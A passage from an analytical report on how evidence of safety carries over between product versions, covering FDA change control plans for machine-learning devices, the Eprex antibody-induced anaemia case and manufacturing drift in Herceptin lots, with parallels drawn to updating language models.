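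The second part, the modification protocol, describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the result against acceptance criteria fixed in advance, and release the update. The manufacturer should keep its test data away from the people and processes that develop the model, and should generally collect those data from different sites. If it plans to use the same test data repeatedly, it should explain to FDA how it will avoid gradually tailoring the model to them. If a change fails the evaluation, the manufacturer should record the failure and abandon the change, but it may test again if it can trace the problem to something unrelated to the plan.

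The third part is the impact assessment, in which the manufacturer compares the device as it would be after each change with the original. The manufacturer explains the benefits and risks, and how the tests will control those risks. It must also consider how one change would affect another, and the combined effect of making them all.

FDA's six worked examples of change plans are all hypothetical, although by December 2024 it had reviewed real submissions with such plans, mostly for devices that use machine learning. One example is intensive care software that reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen from a patient monitor, and sounds an alarm when the patient starts to become unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. The plan requires the false alarm rate to fall significantly and sensitivity (the share of real episodes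 that set off the alarm) to stay within a fixed margin of the original device's.

FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is 2 percentage points. The manufacturer then has to show that the retrained model detects more than 88% of episodes. If the model detected 89.5% of 1,000 test episodes, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval would be about 87.6%, and the update would fail. If it detected 89.5% of 4,000 episodes, the lower end would be about 88.5%, and the update would pass. If the retrained model also cut false alarms, the manufacturer could then revise the label, inform users, document the change and release the update without a new submission.

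The manufacturer should also compare each new version with the original device and the most recent version. If each update lowered sensitivity by 1.5 percentage points, then, ignoring sampling error, every update would pass a comparison with its predecessor, yet five updates would reduce sensitivity from 90% to 82.5%. The second update would fail a comparison with the original, because sensitivity would have fallen to 87%.

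### What the manufacturer may change

FDA describes three types of change that may be suitable for a plan:

1. Better performance from retraining on new data, if the patients and the type of input stay the same.
2. New sources of input or new compatible equipment, such as another manufacturer's scanner. A few new inputs, such as the patient's age, may also qualify.
3. Some changes to how the device is used, such as adapting it to a group of patients within the population it already serves.

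The device must always keep its intended use. FDA also expects most changes to the indications for use, meaning the condition and patients a device is for, to fall outside a plan, because the agency would struggle to judge their safety in advance.

Another of FDA's examples shows which changes a plan permits. A program helps primary care providers assess skin lesions from photographs, and its plan allows the manufacturer to add phones and tablets whose cameras are good enough. The manufacturer may add two new smartphones if the program performs equivalently on them. It may not add a camera that records heat, because the plan covers only ordinary cameras. It also may not release a version that advises patients directly, because that would introduce risks the plan does not address.

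FDA is mainly concerned with what goes into the device, what comes out and who relies on it, and how much the manufacturer changes inside the model matters little. FDA is willing to consider plans that change the number of layers in a neural network, provided that the manufacturer justifies each change. In the classification from the first section, this is a much larger change than a new system prompt, but it may need no new submission. Adding a heat-sensing camera would need one.

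A manufacturer also has to carry out the plan as written. In an example about ventilator settings, the manufacturer makes a change that its plan permits but has to use a different reference standard (the answers used to score the model). FDA would require a new submission, even though nothing suggests that the new standard is worse. Departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and FDA could seize it.

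As with biologics, even an improvement can take a product outside the old approval. In a second version of the intensive-care example, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. Its sensitivity and false alarm rate are unchanged, and the predictions might save lives. But the plan contains no method for testing them, so the manufacturer must make a new submission before advertising this ability.

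### Does the old version's record still count?

Change control plans are only a partial parallel to biologics comparability exercises, because the two remove different requirements. After a successful comparability exercise, a manufacturer can avoid a new clinical trial. With a change control plan, a manufacturer can avoid a submission and the wait for a decision, but FDA still expects it to produce the information it would otherwise have submitted for every change and keep it on file. A comparability protocol combines the two procedures. FDA approves the tests in advance, and if the product passes them, the manufacturer can continue to rely on the old trials.

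Some evidence carries over under a change control plan, though mostly implicitly. A manufacturer may run only a subset of the original device's tests on an update if it can justify the difference. FDA also asks whether tests on stored data will be enough for a given change or whether people need to use the updated device. If stored data are enough, any study of the original device in real use still counts as evidence for the updated one.

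This concerns evidence from before the device went on sale. After that, FDA expects manufacturers to keep monitoring safety and performance as they make changes. It asks them to consider how they will track adverse events for different updates, what they will do if an update causes more of them than earlier versions did, and whether they will have criteria for returning to a previous version. A manufacturer that can answer these questions has a separate record for each version and can compare them. But the guidance contains no rule for combining the records, or for deciding how much a good record for the old version should count as evidence about the new one.

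How much of the old version's record counts toward the new version can make a large difference. For example, an old version might have gone through 100,000 uses without a serious adverse event. By a standard approximation, if $n$ independent uses produce no events, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about $3/n$, which is 3 per 100,000 here. The manufacturer then releases an update, which goes through 5,000 uses without an event. The limit for the new version is 60 per 100,000 if only its own uses count, and 2.9 per 100,000 if the old uses count in full. FDA's guidance gives the manufacturer no basis for choosing between these figures or anything in between. The problem is worse if the manufacturer adapts the device to each hospital, as a change plan may allow, because every hospital then has its own model version with a small record.

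Congress was stricter about using an updated device to support another company's application. Many devices reach the American market because FDA finds them substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, known as the predicate. Under section 515C, a company must compare its device with the predicate as FDA originally cleared or approved it, before any changes under a change plan. Hospitals may already be using the updated version, but another company cannot use it as the predicate until FDA has cleared a device with those changes in a later submission. This prevents a chain of comparisons in which FDA has reviewed none of the recent versions.

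One item on FDA's list suggests a way to carry field evidence over to an updated model. FDA asks whether the manufacturer will rerun earlier patients' data on the updated model, and whether it will tell patients and users if the new results differ in a clinically meaningful way. Williams and colleagues did something similar when they had a new language model rewrite the last reply in old conversations.

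For a device with a simple output, this can establish more than a forecast of how often the new version will err. Suppose that the device affects a patient only through its output, so that the same output for the same patient would lead to the same outcome. The risks from the old version $v_0$ and the new version $v_1$ can then differ only because of cases where the outputs differ:

$$|P(Y \mid v_1) - P(Y \mid v_0)| \le P(\text{outputs differ}).$$

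If the new version gives a different answer in 200 of 100,000 stored cases, the rate of harm across all 100,000 can have changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. That limit is too loose to be very useful for a rare harm, but clinicians can examine the 200 cases and see which version was right. For the other 99,800, the old outcomes apply directly to the new version. The argument depends on two assumptions, that future patients resemble past ones and that doctors will not trust the device more or less after the update. A manufacturer can at least check both.

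### Why a narrow intended use makes plans workable

That argument fails for a chatbot, because almost every reply from a new version differs in some way from the old one. Someone would have to decide which differences matter, across every subject users raise. The intensive-care software only decides whether to sound the alarm, and doctors can establish afterwards whether the patient was unstable. Its intended use also determines which patients the test data should represent. A general-purpose model has no such population, and much of what people ask it has no agreed reference standard.

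A narrow use also limits the effect of an ability that nobody planned. The intensive-care software that could predict instability would presumably still sound its alarm only at the onset of instability until the manufacturer released a version that did more. By contrast, if a general-purpose model becomes better at finding flaws in software, users can use that ability on the day of release, whether or not the developer advertises it. Requiring developers to seek approval before making a new claim would do little to control such a model.

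FDA has started to confront these difficulties in medicine with an August 2026 discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. FDA (2026) described the paper as a way to gather views before developing a regulatory framework. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports FDA's concern that such devices may accept open-ended inputs and perform several tasks, and that manufacturers may alter them by changing the model, the prompts, the guardrails or the sources they retrieve. All of this makes it harder to confine a device to its intended use. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor policy, so the existing rules still apply.

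Many of these devices rely on a model that another company developed. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the device maker may know little about the model's training data or architecture. Relying on another company's model would breach Q5E's requirement for a single manufacturer. A device maker can hardly write a plan for changes that its supplier decides on. National Law Review reports that manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying model as well as their own product.

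Since nobody can test every possible input, FDA is considering an approach based on how doctors qualify. The manufacturer would first test a device against benchmarks of clinical knowledge, communication and safe behaviour, then show that it works in real or realistic conditions, for example by running it alongside clinicians without letting it influence care. FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards.

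This is a reasonable response to a product that nobody can test exhaustively, but it would make the unanswered question about field records more pressing. The more FDA relies on monitoring, the more it loses if an update makes the monitoring data irrelevant. The comparison with doctors is of little help here, because a doctor remains the same person after qualifying, while a manufacturer may replace the model.

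Developers of general-purpose models could still borrow part of the method. Before a planned change such as compressing the weights, a developer could decide which behaviours to test, what margins to allow and when to revert to the old version, and could ask an outside body to approve the plan. The results would support claims only about those behaviours. A newly pre-trained model is a harder case because the developer cannot describe in advance what it will be able to do. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models instead relies on comparing the finished model with an earlier one.

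The organisation that deploys a model may be better placed than its developer to carry evidence over from one version to the next. For example, a hospital might use a general-purpose model only to mark referral letters as urgent or routine. When the developer releases a new version, the hospital can run last year's letters through it and have doctors review each one whose label has changed. Where the label is the same, the hospital already knows how the patient fared. The developer cannot offer its other customers the same assurance because it does not know what they use the model for or what happened as a result.

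## Eprex: a rare harm that similarity testing did not reveal

Erythropoietin is a hormone, made mainly in the kidneys, that stimulates the bone marrow to produce red blood cells. People with chronic kidney disease make too little of it and become anaemic, so doctors give them epoetin, a version made in hamster cells. Johnson & Johnson sold epoetin outside the United States as Eprex. In 1998 the company changed one of Eprex's inactive ingredients, and over the next six years about 200 patients developed a severe anaemia that had been almost unknown among users of the drug. Investigators later found no change in the epoetin molecule.

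### A change meant to make the drug safer

Eprex had contained human serum albumin, a protein from donated blood, to keep the epoetin stable. In most countries outside the United States, Johnson & Johnson replaced the albumin with polysorbate 80, a synthetic detergent, and glycine, an amino acid, to remove a hypothetical risk of infection. *Anti-Erythropoietin Antibody Associated Pure Red Cell Aplasia Resolved after Liver Transplantation* names the feared infection as Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder.

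Cheung (2000) concluded that the two formulations were pharmacokinetically equivalent, meaning that the body absorbs and clears them in the same way. The paper, *Comparative pharmacokinetics, safety, and tolerability after subcutaneous administration of recombinant human erythropoietin*, reports two studies, each in 24 healthy men. Every man received one injection of each formulation under the skin, 28 days apart. The second study used five times the dose of the first. The formulations did not differ significantly in peak blood level of epoetin or in total exposure over time in either study, and the men tolerated both well.

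People in the industry were willing to infer clinical results from such findings. In *Pharmaceutical compositions of erythropoietin*, a patent first filed in 2000, Cheung, Natarajan and colleagues (2008) describe another new formulation of epoetin, which still contained albumin. It produced blood levels that matched those of Eprex, and they wrote that it was "therefore expected to be clinically comparable also".

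### How doctors noticed the disease

Pure red cell aplasia is a disease in which the bone marrow almost stops making red cells. In the Eprex cases, patients' immune systems had produced antibodies against the injected epoetin. Because epoetin closely resembles the natural hormone erythropoietin, the antibodies also neutralised the little erythropoietin that patients still made, leaving them worse off than before treatment. Doctors had reported only three such cases in the first decade of epoetin use.

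The first sign was usually that the drug stopped working. *Epoetin alfa (Eprex)* (Wooltorton, 2002) describes a warning about seven Canadian patients whose anaemia worsened months or years after they began treatment. Higher doses did not help, and the patients came to depend on transfusions.

This pattern is easy to misread because, according to *Pure red cell aplasia induced by erythropoiesis-stimulating agents*, most poor responses to such drugs have other causes. *Pure red cell aplasia and anti-erythropoietin antibodies in patients on hemodialysis* (Lacreta, Bucharles and colleagues, 2018) describes a 75-year-old Brazilian woman who was taking a later copy of epoetin alfa. Her haemoglobin fell in the second half of 2015. Her doctors searched for bleeding in the gut, ruled out the destruction of red cells and eventually examined her bone marrow. They had to send her blood to Spain for an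 antibody test, and did not learn that it was positive until August 2016. The delay matters because patients seldom recover without treatment. In a study of 47 patients cited by Lacreta and colleagues, none of the nine who went without immunosuppressant drugs recovered, compared with 78% of those who took them.

*Pure red-cell aplasia and epoetin therapy* (2004) cites 13 cases reported from France between 1998 and 2000, 12 of them in people who had taken Eprex. In the laboratory, antibodies from the French patients prevented red-cell precursors in healthy bone marrow from multiplying, and adding more epoetin did not overcome the effect. Van Regenmortel (2005), in *Immunogenicity of Biopharmaceuticals*, credits a report by the Paris haematologist Nicole Casadevall with prompting the investigation of Eprex.

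*Tungsten-Induced Denaturation and Aggregation of Epoetin Alfa During Primary Packaging* (Seidl, Hainzl and colleagues, 2011) reports 112 cases with documented neutralising antibodies by September 2002. That December, European authorities told doctors to stop injecting Eprex under the skin of patients with kidney disease. By April 2003 the company had replaced the uncoated rubber stoppers in its syringes with coated ones, and the number of new cases fell sharply. Sources differ slightly on the year new cases peaked, but most give 2001 or 2002.

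### Why the published rates differ

The most detailed count comes from *The increased incidence of pure red cell aplasia with an Eprex formulation* (Boven, Stryker and colleagues, 2005), which Johnson & Johnson funded. It reports 46.1 cases per 100,000 patient-years for 2001 to 2003, where one patient-year is one person taking the drug for a year. For the same period, *Pure red-cell aplasia and epoetin therapy* reports 18 per 100,000 for Eprex without albumin and 6 for Eprex with it.

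The figures differ mainly because they describe different groups. Boven and colleagues counted only kidney patients who injected the polysorbate formulation under the skin from syringes with uncoated stoppers. The figure of 18 covers all uses of this albumin-free formulation, including from vials, from syringes with coated stoppers, and by injection into a vein.

The rate can depend heavily on which patients are counted. From 1989 to April 2004, Boven and colleagues found 201 cases among kidney patients in 1,244,970 patient-years of injections under the skin, or 16.1 per 100,000. They found none in 871,098 patient-years of injections into a vein. Combining the two groups would lower the rate to 9.5 per 100,000 without changing any patient's risk.

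The rate also depends on the period measured. For patients using the polysorbate syringes with uncoated stoppers, it was 34.3 over the whole time the syringes were on sale and 46.1 in the three worst years. Publicity may have contributed to the difference, since doctors who had heard of the disease were more likely to look for it and report it.

### Three explanations for the rise

Investigators considered three main causes: chemicals from the syringe stoppers, clumping of the epoetin, and the growing use of injections under the skin.

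The company examined its manufacturing process and finished product and found no irregularity that could explain the disease. Then an experimental form of liquid chromatography, a technique for separating the substances in a sample, showed a series of unexpected peaks, which came from organic compounds in the rubber stoppers. Polysorbate 80 had apparently drawn these compounds out of the rubber, as detergents can. Investigators found them only in syringes that contained polysorbate 80 and had uncoated stoppers, and the amount increased with time and heat.

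In mice, the compounds acted as adjuvants, which strengthen the immune response to another substance. That experiment used ovalbumin, an egg-white protein foreign to mice, so it did not show that the compounds could make the immune system attack one of the body's own hormones.

Boven and colleagues then compared the different forms of Eprex that kidney patients had injected under the skin between 2001 and 2003:

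| Form of Eprex | Cases | Patient-years | Cases per 100,000 patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysorbate 80, syringe with uncoated stopper | 142 | 308,232 | 46.1 |
| Polysorbate 80, syringe with coated stopper | 1 | 38,608 | 2.6 |
| Polysorbate 80, vial | 1 | 27,794 | 3.6 |
| Albumin, vial or syringe | 2 | 42,305 | 4.7 |

If coated and uncoated stoppers had carried the same risk, about 18 patients using coated ones would have fallen ill, but only one did. The vials allow a second comparison because they held the polysorbate formulation without the syringe stopper. At the rate for uncoated syringes, there would have been about 13 cases among patients using vials, but there was only one.

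This is good evidence against the stoppers, though it depends on how the researchers classified the patients. Twenty-five of the 142 patients in the first row had also used coated syringes, and the researchers counted them all in the uncoated group, which assumes part of what the study was meant to test. When Boven and colleagues excluded patients who had used more than one form, the rate for uncoated syringes was still 15 times that for coated ones. But the coated group had only one case, so the 95% confidence interval for that ratio ran from 2.6 to 579.

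The second explanation is that epoetin became less stable without albumin, particularly when warm, and formed clumps. The immune system might respond to a large clump as it would to a virus, because both have a repetitive surface. *Antibody-mediated pure red cell aplasia related with epoetin-beta pegol (C.E.R.A.)* presents this as an alternative to the stopper hypothesis.

van Regenmortel, who advised Johnson & Johnson on the investigation, reports that recent batches of the drug substance contained no more clumps than old ones. The finished product had well under 2% at the end of its shelf life. Mice did not produce antibodies even to epoetin that was more than half clumped, though he cautions that such experiments predict human reactions poorly.

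Seidl and colleagues, several of whom worked for the rival manufacturer Sandoz, doubt that an adjuvant alone can make the immune system attack one of the body's own proteins. They investigated two patients who developed neutralising antibodies in a trial of HX575, Sandoz's near-copy of Eprex. The syringes contained none of the suspect rubber compounds. Some contained tungsten, probably from the metal pins used to make them, and the tungsten had caused some of the epoetin to unfold and clump. Clumps made up as much as 5.1% of the epoetin in one syringe.

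The HX575 cases suggest that epoetin can provoke these antibodies even when rubber is not involved. But Eprex batches in the same trial contained at least as many clumps, and neither affected patient had received those batches. The Eprex clumps broke up more easily, so the kind of clump may matter as well as the amount.

Injection under the skin clearly contributed. If injections into a vein had carried the same risk, Boven and colleagues would have found about 140 cases among the patients who received them, but they found none. A plausible explanation is that an injection under the skin leaves the drug concentrated near immune cells, whereas blood dilutes it at once. But greater use of this route cannot by itself explain the rise in cases, because only ten occurred in almost 600,000 patient-years of injecting the albumin formulation under the skin.

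The fall in cases does little to show whether clumping or leaching caused the rise. *Pure red-cell aplasia and epoetin therapy* reports an 83% drop in incidence after hospitals and doctors changed how they stored, handled and injected Eprex. But keeping the drug cold would have reduced both, and the coated stoppers arrived at about the same time. The product comparison favours leachates as the cause, with injection under the skin as a condition for it, but clumping may have played a part in some cases.

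### How much exposure a rare harm needs

A clinical trial would probably not have revealed the problem. Take a rate of 27 cases per 100,000 patient-years, which lies between the published figures of 18 and 46. If cases occur independently at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $N$ patient-years is

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda N}.$$

A company that followed 1,000 patients for a year would have a probability of $e^{-0.27}$, or about 76%, of seeing no case. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, it would need about 11,000 patient-years, enough to expect three cases. It would need about 6,500 patient-years if the rate were 46 per 100,000, and about 17,000 if the rate were 18 per 100,000. The same formula applies to rare failures in a language model, with independent conversations in place of patient-years.

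The studies that found the two formulations equivalent were far smaller. Counting 28 days for each of the 48 men after his injection of the new formulation gives 3.7 patient-years, or about a thousandth of an expected case. Even that is an overestimate, because the men were healthy and received the new formulation only once.

Following more people for less time would not have solved the problem. Boven and colleagues cite an average of 9.1 months between first exposure to Eprex and diagnosis. A one-month trial of 132,000 people would also provide 11,000 patient-years, but it would end before most cases appeared.

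Doctors noticed the harm partly because the disease had been so rare. In *Three-year safety observation of subcutaneous administration of epoetin-zeta*, Patsialas, Fowler and colleagues (2023) followed kidney patients taking another near-copy of Eprex and found 3.37 blood clots and related events, including heart attacks, per 100 patient-years. If the new formulation had instead caused 27 more of these events per 100,000 patient-years, the rate would have risen by less than 1%. Probably nobody would have noticed, even though just as many people would have been harmed.

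### The measurements were right and the inference was wrong

Nothing suggests that Cheung's measurements were wrong. The two formulations delivered epoetin to the blood in much the same way, so the evidence that Eprex treats anaemia could reasonably carry over, but the evidence on antibodies could not. In the notation of the first section, $A$ had stayed the same while $P(Y \mid A, v)$ had risen.

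A broader laboratory comparison might have helped. Storing the new syringes for several months and then testing their contents with the right form of chromatography would presumably have revealed the extra peaks before any patient fell ill. But someone would still have had to decide whether traces of rubber compounds mattered, and most patients exposed to them came to no harm.

The case shows that a match on measured attributes gives no assurance about a harm whose cause nobody is measuring. It is not evidence that Q5E fails, because the change was made about six years before ICH's members adopted the guideline, which covers both immune reactions and substances leaching from containers. One case also cannot show how often comparability assessments go wrong.

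Manufacturers and regulators have since looked for this harm directly. *Evaluation of the safety and immunogenicity of subcutaneous HX575 epoetin alfa* tested 416 kidney patients for antibodies during roughly ten months of treatment. Seven had antibodies that bound to erythropoietin, but none had neutralising antibodies. A study of this size could easily miss the disease itself, but it is more likely to detect antibodies, which may appear in more people and before the anaemia. It is less clear how well these antibodies predict disease, since four of the seven patients later tested negative while still taking the drug.

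Patsialas and colleagues looked for the disease itself in 6,346 patients across 12 European countries between 2010 and 2020. They found one case, a reported rate of 8.4 per 100,000 patient-years. At the peak Eprex rate, they would have expected about four or five cases, depending on which of the article's two inconsistent exposure figures is correct. A single case is therefore reassuring, and they conclude that the rate was substantially below that of Eprex in 2002. But their 95% confidence interval extends to 54.9 per 100,000, above the Eprex rate of 45 they used for comparison.

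## Trastuzumab: gradual drift in a marketed product

Johnson & Johnson changed Eprex deliberately and compared the new formulation with the old one. A biologic can also change without doctors hearing of it, while its name and label stay the same. The best-documented case is trastuzumab, an antibody that FDA approved in September 1998 and that is sold as Herceptin for breast cancers with too much of a protein called HER2. By the end of 2016, a company developing a copy had found that, in laboratory tests, some recent lots were about half as good as earlier ones at making immune cells kill cancer cells.

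### How a missing sugar strengthens an antibody

Trastuzumab is a Y-shaped antibody. Its two arms attach to HER2 on a cancer cell, which slows the cell's growth. Its stem can attach to FcγRIIIa, a receptor on natural killer cells and certain other immune cells. When the antibody attaches to both cells at once, it prompts the immune cell to kill the cancer cell, a process called antibody-dependent cell-mediated cytotoxicity (ADCC).

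The stem carries chains of sugars, and most of them include a sugar called fucose. Molecules without fucose bind more tightly to the immune cell's receptor, so they produce stronger ADCC. Molecules rich in mannose also increase ADCC. Both kinds make up a small share of the drug, so a shift of a few percentage points can have a large effect.

Most of the evidence that ADCC helps patients comes from animals. In mice without working versions of the receptor, trastuzumab did not stop tumours from growing. In other mice, a fucose-free version of trastuzumab more than doubled the median time before tumours progressed. These experiments suggest that ADCC matters, but they compare extremes, so they don't show how losing half of it would affect a patient.

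### What testing of marketed lots revealed

Samsung Bioepis, a South Korean company developing a trastuzumab biosimilar called SB3, needed to know what it had to match. *Drifts in ADCC-related quality attributes of Herceptin®* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2017) describes how the company bought European and American Herceptin from distributors and tested it over five years, analysing up to 103 lots with expiry dates from March 2015 to December 2019.

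Lots that expired before August 2018 were very consistent. After that the sugars changed twice, as the eleven lots that Kim and colleagues report in detail show:

| Expiry date | Lots | Without fucose | Rich in mannose | With galactose | ADCC relative to a standard lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 to June 2018 | 4 | 7.4–8.7% | 1.4–2.1% | 38–46% | 83–133% |
| September 2018 to February 2019 | 4 | 4.5–4.7% | 1.4–2.3% | 19–23% | 42–59% |
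| July to December 2019 | 3 | 6.3–6.6% | 3.0–5.2% | 23–27% | 80–89% |

Average ADCC in these lots fell from 103% to 51%, then recovered to 85%. Kim and colleagues call both changes drifts, but the first was closer to a sudden drop. Across all the lots they tested, fucose measurements for lots expiring before August 2018 did not overlap with those for lots expiring after it. Because the lots are dated by expiry, the changes happened earlier than these dates. The journal received the paper in December 2016, when lots expiring in late 2019 were already on sale.

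Purity, binding to HER2 and the drug's direct effect on cancer cell growth stayed steady. A comparison limited to those attributes would have shown the old and new lots to be highly similar.

The later recovery did not restore the original product. ADCC rose partly because more molecules were rich in mannose, while galactose, another sugar, stayed at about half its earlier level. Mannose-rich antibodies also tend to leave the blood sooner. Two lots with similar ADCC can therefore differ in other ways.

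It is unclear why the sugars changed. Broer, Knapen and colleagues (2024), in *Monoclonal antibody biosimilars for cancer treatment*, use "drift" only for unintended or unknown manufacturing changes and call deliberate ones "evolution". Herceptin's manufacturer may well have noticed the change, or even made it deliberately. However, *The FDA's adoption of Bayesian methodology* reports that routine surveillance after approval did not detect it and that the developers of two biosimilars did. Samsung Bioepis later extended its count to 154 lots and found the same two shifts, according to The Center for Biosimilars' *When Analytical Characterization of a Biosimilar Reveals Shifts in Quality Attributes*.

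### Did the weaker lots harm patients?

Samsung Bioepis had also run a trial of SB3 against Herceptin, and some of the Herceptin came from the weaker lots. The trial randomly assigned 875 women with early or locally advanced breast cancer to one of the two drugs, alongside chemotherapy before surgery. At surgery, 51.7% of the SB3 group had no invasive cancer left in the breast, compared with 42.0% of the Herceptin group. The copy appeared to work better than the original, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference extended beyond the trial's equivalence margin of 13 percentage points.

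*Three-year follow-up from a phase 3 study of SB3 (a trastuzumab biosimilar)* (Pivot, Pegram and colleagues, 2019) reports on 367 of these women, followed for a median of about 40 months. The main measure of benefit was event-free survival, the time until the cancer returned or progressed, or the patient died. Such events occurred in 17 of 186 women on SB3 and 31 of 181 on Herceptin.

They then divided the Herceptin group by lot. Events occurred in 26 of the 126 women (20.6%) who had received at least one vial from a drifted lot before surgery, and in five of the 55 (9.1%) who had received none. Pivot and colleagues estimated that the hazard, or event rate at any given time, was 5.31 times as high for the women who had received drifted lots (95% confidence interval 1.74 to 16.25).

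Nobody had planned this comparison when the trial began. Researchers who choose a comparison after seeing the results have many to choose from, and some will look striking by chance. Pivot and colleagues entered several factors into a statistical model and kept those that passed a 10% significance threshold. If seven independent factors had no effect, at least one would pass that threshold about half the time. But ADCC was not an arbitrary choice, because Kim and colleagues had reported the drift in 2017, before the first survival analysis by lot appeared in December 2018.

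The comparison was also not randomised, because the trial assigned women at random to SB3 or Herceptin but not to particular lots of Herceptin. The two lot groups may therefore have differed in when and where they received treatment. Pivot and colleagues had ADCC measurements for only 12 of the 25 lots and classified the others by expiry date. They counted a woman as exposed whether she had received one weak vial or many.

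The small number of events also makes the result uncertain. In the raw figures, exposed women were 2.3 times as likely to have an event, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 5.6, which includes no difference. The published figure of 5.31 comes from a model that also adjusts for whether the cancer had disappeared by the time of surgery. Weaker ADCC could itself have affected that response, so adjusting for it is questionable. The estimate depends too much on the choice of model to be a reliable measure of any harm.

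The unexposed women may also have been lucky. Kuznar (2018), in *Trastuzumab ADCC May Affect Outcomes in HER2+ Breast Cancer*, reports that 1.8% of them, or one woman out of 55, had a recurrence in the first two years. *Batch Variation in Trastuzumab Study Affects Outcomes*, from The Center for Biosimilars, reports that exposed women still fared worse after four years. But the randomised comparison between SB3 and Herceptin showed no significant difference, with event-free survival of 83.4% and 80.7% respectively. Women on SB3, none of whom had received a weak lot, had an estimated hazard 1.6 times that of the unexposed Herceptin group. That difference could easily be chance, but if the weak lots explained the whole gap, we would expect these two groups to have similar hazards.

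A final analysis, published in 2023, again found a higher risk in the exposed group. The Center for Biosimilars notes that the groups were unequal and the study too small to settle questions of survival. Three of the 2019 paper's authors worked for Samsung Bioepis, which had a commercial interest in showing that the Herceptin lots were at fault.

The weaker lots plausibly helped some patients less, because the laboratory results, the animal experiments and the direction of the trial results are all consistent with this. The size of the effect is unknown, but even if it was negligible, the manufacturer was relying on trials from the 1990s while selling lots with a markedly different level of a relevant activity. Kim and colleagues could not determine whether the earlier, stronger lots matched the material in those trials, because their record begins with lots that expired in 2015.

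### Shifts and stability in other antibodies

Other marketed biologics shifted before Herceptin did. Kyung Ah Kim (2018), in slides for Samsung Bioepis, lists higher levels of fucose-free molecules and stronger ADCC in some batches of the cancer antibody rituximab from 2010 onwards. Etanercept, an arthritis drug that fuses part of an antibody to a receptor, had two distinct sugar profiles in some batches after 2009. In *On the achievable consistency of glycan distribution in biomanufacturing of therapeutic mAbs*, Zhu, Shipman and colleagues at FDA (2026) report that in these shifts one fucose-free form in rituximab rose from 0.4% to 1.2% of the sugars, and a major form in etanercept fell from 50% to 30%. They call the shifts abrupt and think manufacturing changes probably caused them.

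Pertuzumab, which doctors give with trastuzumab, has also varied. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Drifts in N-Linked Glycosylation Result in ADCC Potency Variation of Perjeta®*, tested 13 lots bought in China, with expiry dates from August 2020 to October 2021. The share of molecules without fucose ranged from 4.2% down to 1.8%, and the maximum ADCC response ranged from about 100% of the reference lot's down to 70%. Most of the later lots were weaker, but one that expired in August 2021 resembled those from a year earlier.

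The usual way of measuring potency would have hidden part of this change. Laboratories often compare the doses at which two lots reach half of their own maximum effect. By that measure, one pertuzumab lot was 91% as potent as the reference, but its maximum effect was only 72% as large. It needed nearly the same dose to reach half of a much lower maximum. Yao and colleagues therefore recommend checking that the whole dose-response curves have the same shape before summarising the difference in one number.

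Adalimumab, sold as Humira, is the main counterexample. Tebbey and colleagues examined 544 batches made at four sites, in the United States, Puerto Rico, Spain and Singapore, in tanks of five sizes from 3,000 to 20,000 litres. The sugar patterns and electrical charge stayed as steady as the binding strength. AbbVie attributes this consistency to using the same process controls and tests at every site and monitoring the results for trends. The analysis left out another 13 batches that AbbVie had rejected because of impurities.

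Independent evidence supports AbbVie's account. Zhu and colleagues bought 12 lots of adalimumab and 14 of trastuzumab between 2018 and 2022. The most common sugar form made up 65 to 67% in adalimumab and 34 to 39% in trastuzumab. Other forms drifted by about one percentage point. Trastuzumab had therefore become fairly steady by then. A manufacturer can evidently keep a complicated product nearly constant for years.

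Zhu and colleagues conclude that these small changes are unlikely to affect patients. They are probably right, but part of their argument is that the batches were in safe and effective use at the time, which is weak evidence unless someone compares outcomes between batches. Broer and colleagues call drifts rare and count only two reports among cancer antibodies, although they leave out pertuzumab. The true number is hard to estimate because an outsider has to buy and test batches for years to find a drift.

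### Why small differences add up

Trastuzumab's first shift was large enough that comparing new lots with recent ones would have revealed it, as long as the comparison included ADCC. A series of small changes is harder to catch. With the intensive-care software, for example, five updates could each pass a comparison with the previous version and together lower sensitivity from 90% to 82.5%.

Similarity in this sense is not transitive: A may be similar to B, and B to C, without A being similar to C. If $d(v_i, v_j)$ is the difference between two versions and each of $k$ changes stays within a margin $m$, the most that follows is

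$$d(v_0, v_k) \le k\,m.$$

A product can drift even when the changes go in different directions. Suppose each change moves an attribute up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the acceptance margin is 10 points. Almost 99% of individual changes would pass. But the standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of the number of changes, so after nine changes it would be 12 points. The product would then have about a 40% chance of being more than 10 points from where it began.

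### Comparing with a fixed reference

The obvious remedy is to compare every new version with the material used in the pivotal trial, the main trial that supported approval. Manufacturers following Q5E already consider whether earlier changes have added up. The trial material is the right reference because its effects on patients are known, whereas the only evidence for a recent batch may be that it resembled the one before.

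Manufacturers should therefore keep samples from the trial, but proteins degrade. Adalimumab's active substance, for example, had an approved shelf life of 60 months in 2009, after two extensions. Measurements last longer than samples, but laboratory methods change, so a new reading may differ from an old one only because the instrument is different.

A stable public standard can help reveal drift. *The First WHO International Standard for Adalimumab* (Wadhwa, Bird and colleagues, 2021) describes one that the World Health Organization established in October 2019. It consists of ampoules of freeze-dried antibody stored at −20 °C, with units for four activities, including ADCC. When laboratories measured their samples against a common standard, their results agreed more closely. But the standard came 17 years after adalimumab's approval in 2002, so it can help reveal only later drift.

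Tracking trends is also useful, because a slow change may be hard to see by comparing any two batches. Zhu and colleagues grouped batches by expiry date and tested whether the groups differed more than the batches within each group did. In trastuzumab, the most common sugar form varied by 4.4 percentage points, with no significant difference between the groups. Another form varied by 1.1 points, but the groups did differ, and its level was falling. The first form would be more likely to breach a limit on individual batches, although only the second shows evidence of drift.

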